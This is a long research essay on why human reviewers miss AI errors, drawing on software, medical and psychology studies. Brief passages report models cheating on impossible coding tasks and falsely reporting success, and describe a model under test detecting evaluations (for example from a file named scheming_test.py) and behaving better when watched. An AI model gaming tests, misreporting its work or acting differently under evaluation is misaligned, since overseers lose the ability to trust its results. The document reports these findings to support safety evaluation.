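Engineers met a similar problem in the 1980s. Some proposed making software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, then running the versions side by side and accepting the majority's output. This works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 independently written versions on a million inputs each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

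Programs written separately can fail on the same inputs even if the programmers shared no false belief. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a mathematical treatment of these coincident errors. Its central idea is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately are all more likely to write code that fails on them. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* summarizes the result that versions developed independently do not fail independently.

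The same reasoning applies to the clinician and the model. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients are hard to diagnose, and that the clinician and the model err independently within that group and within the other 900. The following invented rates reproduce the example's totals exactly.

| | Ordinary cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clinician wrong | 54 (6%) | 41 (41%) | 95 |
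| Model wrong | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 75 |
| Both wrong | 2.7 | 12.3 | 15 |

Among the hard cases, both are wrong in 41% × 30%, or 12.3%. Among the ordinary cases, it is 6% × 5%, or 0.3%. Together these make 15 joint errors, although nothing connects the two diagnosticians except that they find the same patients difficult. In general,

share both wrong = (clinician's error rate × model's error rate) + covariance

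The covariance measures how much the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. It is zero if every case is equally hard. Here it is 0.0079, slightly more than the 0.0071 expected under independence.

A high count of joint errors is therefore not evidence of shared misconceptions by itself. Finding those would require comparing the wrong answers as well, or comparing joint errors among cases of equal difficulty. Shared difficulty may still lead to misses, since a clinician who could not have diagnosed the patient alone may be unable to tell that the model's diagnosis is wrong. But these misses come from ignorance rather than a false belief. The remedies differ because a clinician who knows that a case is hard can ask a colleague, while one who holds a misconception sees no need to.

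For two programs written in the same way, the covariance of their failures cannot be negative, because inputs that are hard for one are on average hard for the other. The covariance can be smaller or even negative if the programs are written using different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* showed that developing versions with diverse methods makes joint failure less likely. A doctor and a language model acquire their skills in very different ways, so one might expect their errors to overlap less than those of two doctors or two models.

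### How much people and models overlap

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of this in medicine. It compares 40,762 sets of diagnoses by physicians with the output of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases. Each model listed its five most probable diagnoses. When two models were both wrong about the most likely diagnosis, they gave the same wrong answer more often than a physician and a model who were both wrong. Adding one physician's diagnoses improved every model's results, even though most of the models outperformed the average physician.

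A serious objection to the argument from shared misconceptions is that if models mostly repeated physicians' mistaken beliefs, physicians' and models' wrong answers should match more often than they do.

However, the same data also show that physicians and models tended to fail on the same cases. Physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases, but in 62% to 70% of the cases where the model had left it out, depending on the model. That is 1.3 to 1.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent, and the ratio could not have exceeded about 2 because physicians missed about half of all cases. Physicians and models often gave different wrong answers, though, so the overlap looks more like shared difficulty than shared belief.

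The exact figures may not carry over to a clinic. Physicians could submit as few as one diagnosis, while the models had to give five, so some of the physicians' misses may be due to shorter lists. An editorial panel also selected the cases, perhaps for their educational value, so they could have been harder than usual. The models are now several generations old, and these results don't show whether stronger ones have the same human biases.

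In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and image classifiers label distorted photographs. They estimated how strongly two labellers' confidence was correlated, after allowing for the correct answer. On the less distorted pictures, the correlation was about 0.7 between two people and about 0.4 between a person and a classifier. A human reviewer is thus less likely to share a classifier's errors than another person's, though still more likely than chance.

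Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked neuroscientists and three of Meta's 2023 Llama 2 models to tell real research abstracts from versions with altered results. The models agreed more with one another about which abstracts were hard than they did with the experts. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judgments, adding a person improved every team of models, even though the models were more accurate than the experts. Without that weighting, teams with a person were no longer reliably better, so different errors apparently help little unless someone can tell whose answer to trust.

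### From separate answers to review

In all these comparisons, the person and the model answered separately, and a formula combined their answers or counted their errors. A reviewer instead sees the model's answer and decides whether to accept it, which can raise or lower the miss rate.

In the example with 75 model errors, the clinician working alone would have been wrong in 15 cases and right in 60. Suppose the model's unexpected diagnosis leads the clinician to think again and catch the error in five of the 15, but the clinician accepts the model's wrong diagnosis in 20 of the 60. The clinician then misses 30 errors, or 40% rather than 20%. In two-thirds of these, the clinician would have diagnosed the case correctly without the model, so shared misconceptions cannot explain those misses.

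Reviewers can also influence the model. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial in which the model reproduced all of the clinician's listed diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% when it answered first. A reviewer who tells the model what they suspect before asking its opinion may get their own misconception back as apparent confirmation.

Separate answers are therefore a poor guide to the overall miss rate, but they are more useful for identifying the errors that careful review would leave behind. A clinician who writes down a diagnosis before looking at the model's could avoid many of the 20 misses caused by giving in to the model. This would not help where both had independently reached the same wrong diagnosis, and it might make things worse, since the clinician would take the agreement as a sign that the diagnosis was right.

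Common misconceptions may be easier to guard against than other errors because people can list them. Every question in *TruthfulQA* comes with a source for the correct answer, and the participant with internet access got nearly all of them right. A hospital or publisher could give its reviewers a list of common myths in its field, or have software search for them. Such a list would help with myths that experts have already identified, but it could not include novel fabrications.

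But a list includes only the beliefs that its compilers recognize as false, so it will omit a misconception that everyone in the profession holds. Looking things up has a similar limitation, because reviewers look up what they doubt, and they don't doubt their own beliefs. Requiring them to check every claim would solve this, but reviews would take much longer. Some shared mistakes are also omissions, which leave no false belief to look up. The developer who said they would forget about IPv6 would have needed a reminder to think of it. The reference answers are also open to dispute. An outside researcher who checked 100 of the questions disagreed with Lin and colleagues on 7%, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreements were the researcher's mistakes.

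Differences between reviewers offer more protection. If 15% of reviewers hold a false belief, the chance that two random reviewers both hold it is 0.15², or about 2%. For a belief held by 35%, it is about 12%. Experience with the subject also matters. About a fifth of the participants in the autism survey had a close relationship with an autistic person, and *When Machines Get It Wrong* suggests this may have helped people reject the myths.

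These calculations assume that the second reviewer's beliefs are independent of the first's, the assumption that failed for the 27 programs. Colleagues often trained in the same place or learned from the same textbook. Suppose half the departments in a large profession teach a false rule, which all their staff believe, and the other half do not. A reviewer chosen at random has a 50% chance of believing the rule. A second reviewer from the same department will believe it whenever the first does, so both will miss the error half the time, as one would alone. If the second reviewer comes from another department chosen at random, the chance that both believe it falls to about 25%.

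## Why unfamiliar errors can escape a reviewer's attention

Schneier and Sanders give examples of checks designed around the ways people go wrong. Surgical teams count their instruments before closing a wound because people sometimes leave one inside, and casinos rotate their dealers because dealers start to make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Human mistakes also tend to cluster, which helps a reviewer decide where to look. Someone who makes one mistake in calculus, for example, will probably make others.

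They argue that language models give a reviewer far fewer clues about where the errors will be. A model might be as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to make a mistake in calculus, and the wording is equally confident either way. Someone who uses a model for a business problem can't stop checking after confirming that it has the sources of profit right, because it might still "forget what money is".

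Bowkis and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, apply a similar argument to AI agents that do safety research. An agent writing a test of whether another model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) might save it in a file called scheming_test.py. If the other model can see the file name, it may infer that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which would make the result misleading. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer reading the code for flaws in the experiment may not think about it, even though renaming the file would take seconds.

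The argument holds only if four things are true. AI must make errors where people rarely do, and reviewers must expect it to make them in the same places as people. Reviewers must also look hardest where they expect errors, and they must not quickly learn from working with AI to look elsewhere.

### Where AI errors fall

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) provides measurements of where AI errors fall, which Schneier and Sanders do not. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But its success was not significantly related to how hard people found a problem, and it did worse than people on the easy ones.

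Models newer than GPT-3.5 are still uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a plausible, confident and wrong answer to a similar one. A small change in phrasing or formatting can be enough to cause the error. Researchers call this jagged capability, meaning that a model does well on some tasks people find hard but fails on some they find easy.

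AI errors are more predictable than Schneier and Sanders's phrase "seemingly random" suggests. Bowkis and colleagues list several faults that appear to get worse as tasks get harder, including compelling but false proofs and exaggerated accounts of unfinished work. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from Anthropic, tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A reviewer who paid special attention to the hardest tasks would have been checking the ones where these faults occurred. In the comparison of physicians and language models on written cases, both also tended to fail on the same cases.

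A weaker version of the argument still holds, because reviewers can miss errors in unexpected places even when those errors are a minority. If 70 of a model's 100 errors are in passages that people would find difficult and 30 are in easy ones, a reviewer who reads only the difficult passages will miss the other 30.

Scattered errors also keep reviewers from using one mistake to find others. A reviewer who finds a bad currency conversion in a colleague's report can check the other conversions, since the colleague may have misunderstood how to do them. If a model made the mistake, the other conversions may all be right, and the next error may be a misspelling of the client's name.

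Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some of the oddities resemble human behavior. Models are sensitive to the wording of a question, as are people who answer opinion polls. Some models also recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, perhaps as people do, so a reviewer checking a model's summary of a long contract could reasonably start with the middle clauses.

The claim that models give no sign of doubt also needs qualifying. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most predicted their successes and failures better than chance. A model's predictions can therefore help reviewers see where it is likely to fail, even if the finished work shows no sign of doubt. However, several leading models became more overconfident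 as they worked through long tasks, where reviewers most need reliable predictions. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling their successes from their failures, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

### What people expect AI to get wrong

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people generalize from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants recruited online estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests. The tasks ranged from school subjects, law and business to puzzles chosen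 because models did poorly on them.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained a program to predict which pairs would change them and showed participants more of those. The program predicted that people who saw a wrong answer about chemistry would probably revise their estimate for a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect their estimate for an arithmetic question. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's estimates.

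This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it often failed for Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta. Participants who saw it correctly work out how much of their extra income consumers would spend became more confident that it could do a sum, but it got the sum wrong. Others saw it keep track of football players swapping positions and expected it to solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed.

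Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations fitted each of eight models. For a single question, the score before scaling is

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and b is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer correctly. The weight α sets how much more it matters to doubt a wrong answer than to trust a right one. The researchers estimated b with their program, averaged over many questions and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1.

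GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at α = 1 (0.569) but the lowest at α = 99 (0.379), a setting that suits someone who would use a model only if they were at least 99% sure of it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence because a few good answers lead people to expect too much. However, the best model at α = 99, the much smaller Alpaca, scored only 0.392.

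The low scores overall may matter more for review than the order of the models. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. Someone who gave every question a 50% chance would score 0.5 on any model, which is higher than people scored on any of the eight models. So people tended to trust the models on the questions they got wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested more directly whether people expect AI to struggle where people do. They paid 911 people to predict which of the mathematics problems ChatGPT would solve, and another 222 to predict which ones a randomly chosen person would solve. When the share of people who got a problem wrong was one percentage point higher, the predicted chance of success was 0.65 points lower for the person and 0.32 points lower for ChatGPT.

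On average, participants thought ChatGPT was about 16 percentage points less likely to solve a problem that 70% of people get wrong than one that 20% get wrong (50 × 0.32), although a problem's difficulty for humans did not predict whether ChatGPT solved it. They also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more when it failed on an easy problem than when it failed on a hard one.

The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as for a person, so participants did not simply treat it as another person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found something similar using trivia. Its 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. The researchers had chosen AI systems and people of similar accuracy. Participants who thought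 they had done badly on a set expected another person to have done worse on it too, but hardly changed their estimate for the AI.

Participants who never learned the true scores thought the AI had answered 3.0 more questions per set correctly than they had themselves, and that another person had answered 0.8 more. This suggests a second way for errors to get through. A reviewer who expects AI to struggle where people do will look in the wrong places, but one who expects it to be good at everything may check less carefully throughout, and so miss human-like errors as well as alien ones.

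### Looking for one thing and missing another

Good evidence from medicine indicates that people find more of what they are looking for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists who read the scans routinely missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that type of lesion failed to find any in only 4.5 patients on average.

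The best-known example is the gorilla in the lung scan, which 83% of the radiologists missed. So did all 25 people without medical training who were given the same task. Hults and colleagues also describe an online survey of 699 anaesthetists and trainees, in which only 4.9% reported a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray. In another experiment, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of these radiologists, 66% did not report the mass and 30% did not report the swollen nodes. The mass was outside the chest wall, beyond the area they were searching.

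The gorilla experiment shows how narrow an expert's attention can be during a search, but it is a poor guide to how often reviewers miss errors in text. Psychologists define inattentional blindness as failing to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to something else. Hults and colleagues add that a clear test requires the object to be unrelated to the person's task. The gorilla was unrelated to finding nodules, whereas any error is relevant to a reviewer whose job is to find errors.

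Reading also differs from searching an image, because a radiologist can dismiss a region at a glance, while a reader usually takes sentences in order and has to make some sense of each. But many reviewers are looking for something specific rather than for every possible error. A programmer checking whether new code fixes a particular fault is in much the same position as a radiologist looking for nodules.

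Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test with written work, in *Don't blink*. They gave 90 physicians four radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. They had inserted a stray sentence among the findings about the bones in one report. For 44 physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." For the other 46, it said that the patient's pupils were normal and reacted to light.

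Of the physicians who got the *Doctor Who* line, 75% noticed it. Only 22% noticed the sentence about the pupils, even though a scan of the body can't show how someone's eyes react to light. The physicians knew enough to see this. When the researchers tested the materials on colleagues and told them to look for inserted text, everyone found it easily.

Some physicians may have noticed a sentence without mentioning it, because the researchers never asked about it directly. The sentence about the pupils also reported a harmless, normal finding, which a busy doctor might reasonably ignore. But harmlessness would not explain why a quarter of the physicians who got the *Doctor Who* line failed to report it. The pupil sentence is also a fair model of many AI errors, because it belongs in medical writing but not in that paragraph.

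Experience made no significant difference to whether the physicians noticed the sentences. The evidence from other fields is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, 58% of police trainees failed to see a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* cites evidence that skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice a gorilla walking through a game, but argues that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness. Police officers have reason to watch for guns, but expertise may help less with an error that nobody in the field has had reason to watch for.

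### How quickly experience changes expectations

First expectations matter more when reviewers are slow to learn where a model goes wrong. In the trivia experiment, two-thirds of the participants saw the true scores after every set. They adjusted their estimates of the AI's score over the first four to six sets and then changed them only slowly, without reaching the true figure. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points out of 12 higher than equally accurate people.

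Participants in a study by Kelly and colleagues were also slow to learn what the AI was good and bad at. They expected an AI system that was strong in one topic to be strong in the others, much more than they did with a person, but the AI systems' scores varied across topics about as much as people's did. Participants who saw the less accurate systems perform worse than expected lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had on average been too low.

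Heavy use of AI may not help either. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems on topics such as risk and sharing money. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Participants with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate. The choices had no right answers, so the experiment tested how well people predict a model's behaviour rather than its errors.

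Other results are more encouraging. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants decide 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and told them after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the problems labelled blue, which were easy for them, and 23% of those labelled green, which were hard for them. The AI solved 66% of each kind, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

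By the end, 73% of participants had found this policy when the researchers presented the AI as a "black box". When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as though someone were typing them, 55% found it, and 34% chose the AI for everything. Most people therefore learned a pattern that would be strange in a person, and more of them learned it when nothing encouraged them to think of the AI as a person. But coloured labels and feedback after each decision helped them a great deal, and reviewers have neither.

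A single bad experience can also have a large effect. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people who supervised a technical system with the help of an automated aid. The aid's failures affected their trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. But a reviewer can learn from a failure only if they find out about it, and a reviewer who never hears about an error they let through will remember that work as a success.

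*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to errors in unexpected places. The researchers showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50.

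The average bid fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants bid $0.23 after seeing failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones. This difference was not significant, although the researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more.

The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Two results suggest there may be one. Failures on simple diagrams and failures on complex ones had significantly different effects on how useful participants expected AI to be in general. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on complex ones.

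Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two properties of a tool's pattern of successes and failures. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user expects. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and cannot do. A tool that fails on simple diagrams and succeeds on complex ones has low alignment. But participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, with all the failures at one end, so the pattern was probably equally clear to both groups.

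When alignment is low, a reviewer starts by looking in the wrong places, and low clarity keeps them from later learning where to look. The alien errors that worry Schneier and Sanders cause both problems because they are unexpected and follow no obvious pattern. Anthis and colleagues predict, but have not yet tested, that people would rely less on a tool if its failures were random or depended on something as inconspicuous as an unusual character in a label.

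These experiments measured what people believed about AI or how willing they were to use it, but participants never had to find an error. A reviewer who expects a model to get the easy steps right might still read them, perhaps because the job requires it, and one who thoroughly distrusts the model might still miss an error after hours of reading. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people start with the wrong expectations than that these expectations cause reviewers to miss alien errors.

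### Absurd errors and skimmed pages

People laughed when chatbots recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, which suggests such errors are easy to catch. Most of the physicians noticed the line from *Doctor Who*, and the Moses illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people became worse at recognizing errors in chatbots' answers as the answers became more plausible and fluent. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of the errors current models make in research are still fairly easy to catch.

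People also react strongly to strange errors once they have read them. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents pairs of real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one was a more reasonable misunderstanding than the other. In the researchers' hypothetical example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where in the car to install the seat would be a reasonable misunderstanding, but recommending baby food would not.

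Trust fell 75% more among participants who saw the less reasonable answers. At the end, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable answers. They judged the whole chatbot by one odd answer, and they were mistaken, since most of its answers were very useful.

Much older experiments on automated aids for detecting targets produced a similar result. When the aid failed on easy trials, people trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and performed worse overall. One absurd error may make a reviewer more suspicious of everything else. The reviewer could then miss fewer errors, but partly because they reject more correct work.

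So alien errors can be conspicuous, but only to someone who reads the step that contains them. Each of Dewey's answers was the only thing on display. In a long document, a reviewer reads some steps closely and skims others, and the miss rate depends on both:

miss rate = (share read closely × miss rate when reading closely) + (share skimmed × miss rate when skimming)

Suppose a reviewer closely reads 90% of the steps people find difficult and 30% of the steps they find easy. The table gives invented miss rates for three kinds of error.

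| | Human-like error in a difficult step | Absurd error in an easy step | Alien error that blends into an easy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of such steps read closely | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Miss rate when reading closely | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Miss rate when skimming | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| Overall miss rate | 45% | 19% | 64.5% |

A careful reader misses only 5% of either kind of alien error. The absurd kind is the easiest of the three errors to catch because it stands out even on a skimmed page. The kind that blends in is the hardest because the reviewer seldom reads that part of the page closely. If the reviewer read every step closely, they would miss 40% of the human-like errors, and the first position would be right that those are harder to catch.

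The objection therefore holds for absurd errors, but an error can be alien without looking absurd. A file called scheming_test.py looks well named, since programmers like names that describe what a file contains. Polished writing hides the elementary false steps that Tao found in AI proofs.

Which position is right depends partly on how much of the work reviewers read closely. Someone checking a one-paragraph email can consider every sentence and will probably catch an alien error. The same person reviewing 2,000 lines of code has to choose which parts to read closely. If they choose the parts that a human programmer would have found difficult, they have a good chance of missing an elementary error elsewhere.

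### Whether reviewers can learn an unfamiliar pattern

Calculators fail in ways that no person does. As Anthis and colleagues point out, they are superhuman at arithmetic but incapable of language, and people rely on them without hesitation. Nobody assumes that a calculator can write because it can divide. Its limits are alien, but they cause little trouble because everyone knows them.

Reviewers can learn some of the limits of language models in the same way. A programmer who knows that models sometimes call functions that don't exist can look up each unfamiliar function. A researcher who has heard of scheming_test.py can check the file names in the next experiment. Neither needs to understand why a model makes the error, and a colleague can warn them about it in one sentence.

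Misconceptions that reviewers share with the AI are harder to guard against than elementary slips, unless someone has already identified them, because reviewers don't doubt their own beliefs. A reviewer who misses an elementary slip already knows enough to correct it and needs only a reason to look. Over time, recurring alien errors should therefore become easier to catch than errors that match a reviewer's misconceptions.

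That advantage depends on the errors following a pattern. A calculator has a few fixed limits, while a language model may fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another. A reviewer who knows that a model sometimes makes elementary mistakes in unpredictable places should check everything, but knowing this is little help with 2,000 lines to read. Warnings are most useful when they describe a particular kind of error, such as invented functions, and least useful for errors that have never appeared before.

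People may also be unable to see some alien errors. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can identify who wrote a text from subtle clues. Suppose a researcher renames the revealing file and removes every mention of testing from the code. The model under test might still recognize from the style that another AI system wrote the scenario, and infer that it is a test. Even a researcher who knows such leaks are possible could read every line without finding one. They would have to run an experiment to detect the leak, such as checking whether a model can tell these tests from ordinary tasks.

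## What reviewers miss in experiments with wrong AI output

Most experiments with planted AI errors come from medicine, and the doctors in them accepted much of the wrong output they saw. The experiments are less useful for learning which kinds of error are hardest to catch, because nearly all the planted errors were plausible mistakes that a doctor might also make.

### Wrong suggestions on medical scans

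*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product but was actually a simulation. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

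| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. A hospital that looked only at those cases would not find out how heavily its junior radiologists relied on the AI.

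The comparison does not include mammograms read without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly alone, the right suggestions would have added about 20 percentage points and the wrong ones would have subtracted about 40.

Another radiologist might have suggested the same wrong BI-RADS category, so these errors were human-like in content. Some may still have been alien because they occurred on cases a radiologist would be unlikely to get wrong, for example if the system called an obviously healthy breast suspicious, but the published comparison does not separate them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that radiologists follow familiar kinds of wrong advice, but it does not show whether they would follow stranger advice less.

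*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. On half the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

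The false findings included harmless vessel variations that can look like an aneurysm. Even the very experienced readers, working without AI, had some suspicion in 11 of their 30 readings. So these errors were human-like in place and content, and the most experienced readers still resisted them. But each group had only three readers, and experience protected readers much less in the mammography experiment.

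An AI can also mislead a radiologist by marking nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the median share readers caught fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

This is the closest that the experiments on scans come to a test of alien errors, because the AI missed cancers that a competent person usually finds. Readers missed about 29% of these cancers when working alone, but about 61% with the AI. They probably searched less carefully, or doubted what they saw, when the AI had marked nothing. If so, they missed more because they relied on the AI, whether or not its errors were strange. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen a set of cases in which the AI made unusually many errors.

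### Wrong diagnoses in writing

Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested wrong advice from a language model in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

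Physicians who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the differences on the three with faulty advice were about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for diagnosis.

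Everyone in the trial had been through the training, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group that worked without AI. Like the mammography experiment, it compared wrong advice with right advice, and it did not vary how strange the wrong advice was.

A shared misconception cannot explain some of the bad decisions that radiology residents made in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, because in those cases they had read the image correctly. The residents assessed breast images and recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, happened in 4.3% of evaluations.

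However, doctors do not accept everything a model tells them. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access to GPT-4 evidently did not benefit from much of its correct advice, either because they rejected it or never asked for it.

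Sánchez suggests a reason why AI helps with scans but not with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked region by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly. If this explanation is right, a physician who cannot do that reasoning can rely on little besides general trust in the model, and will tend to accept right and wrong advice at similar rates.

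### False statements and omissions

Some planted-error studies compare false statements with omissions rather than human-like errors with alien ones. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the drafts as needed. Four drafts contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

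*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compares these results by type of error. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the false statements and about the same share of the omissions. Fox and colleagues cautiously conclude that people do miss omissions, but no more often than they miss false statements.

That conclusion rests on very little data. If six of 20 physicians catch an error, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%. The four faulty drafts also provide only one or two examples of each type of error, so any difference between types could be due to the particular drafts.

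Language models that act as reviewers are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered statements. Fox and colleagues built pairs of medical notes from consultations, with one complete note and one containing a single error. They tested eight ways of asking a model to judge the notes against the transcript. When the error was an added or altered statement, the models scored the faulty note below the good one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text for the model to check.

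The same reasoning ought to apply to people. Williams (2026) makes this argument about legal drafting in *From Process to Evidence*. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but if the draft leaves out the decision that governs the dispute, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. The lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research. Williams concludes that reviewing the draft cannot reveal it even in principle.

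Reviewers can notice omissions when they bring their own knowledge or have the source in front of them. A lawyer who knows the governing decision will notice its absence, and a doctor can compare a summary with the original record. Fox and colleagues collected the published figures on how well people catch omissions. In a study for *CARE* (2026), a tool that flags possible errors in medical summaries, clinicians who could see the source caught 50.4% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues regard that as an optimistic upper limit, and the study had only three clinicians. In another study, 12 radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, and individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%. A missing word is easier to catch than a missing fact because the sentence around it usually reads oddly.

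These rates come from different tasks, so comparing them with the 25% to 35% in Biro's experiment cannot show that omissions are easy to catch. On the same kind of error, the worst radiologist missed 58% and the best missed 8%, a bigger gap than most differences between types of error in experiments.

Even if reviewers miss omissions and false statements at the same rate, more omissions than false statements may remain in the finished work. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written medical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. If a set of notes has 70 omissions and 30 false statements, and doctors miss 70% of each, then 49 omissions and 21 false statements remain.

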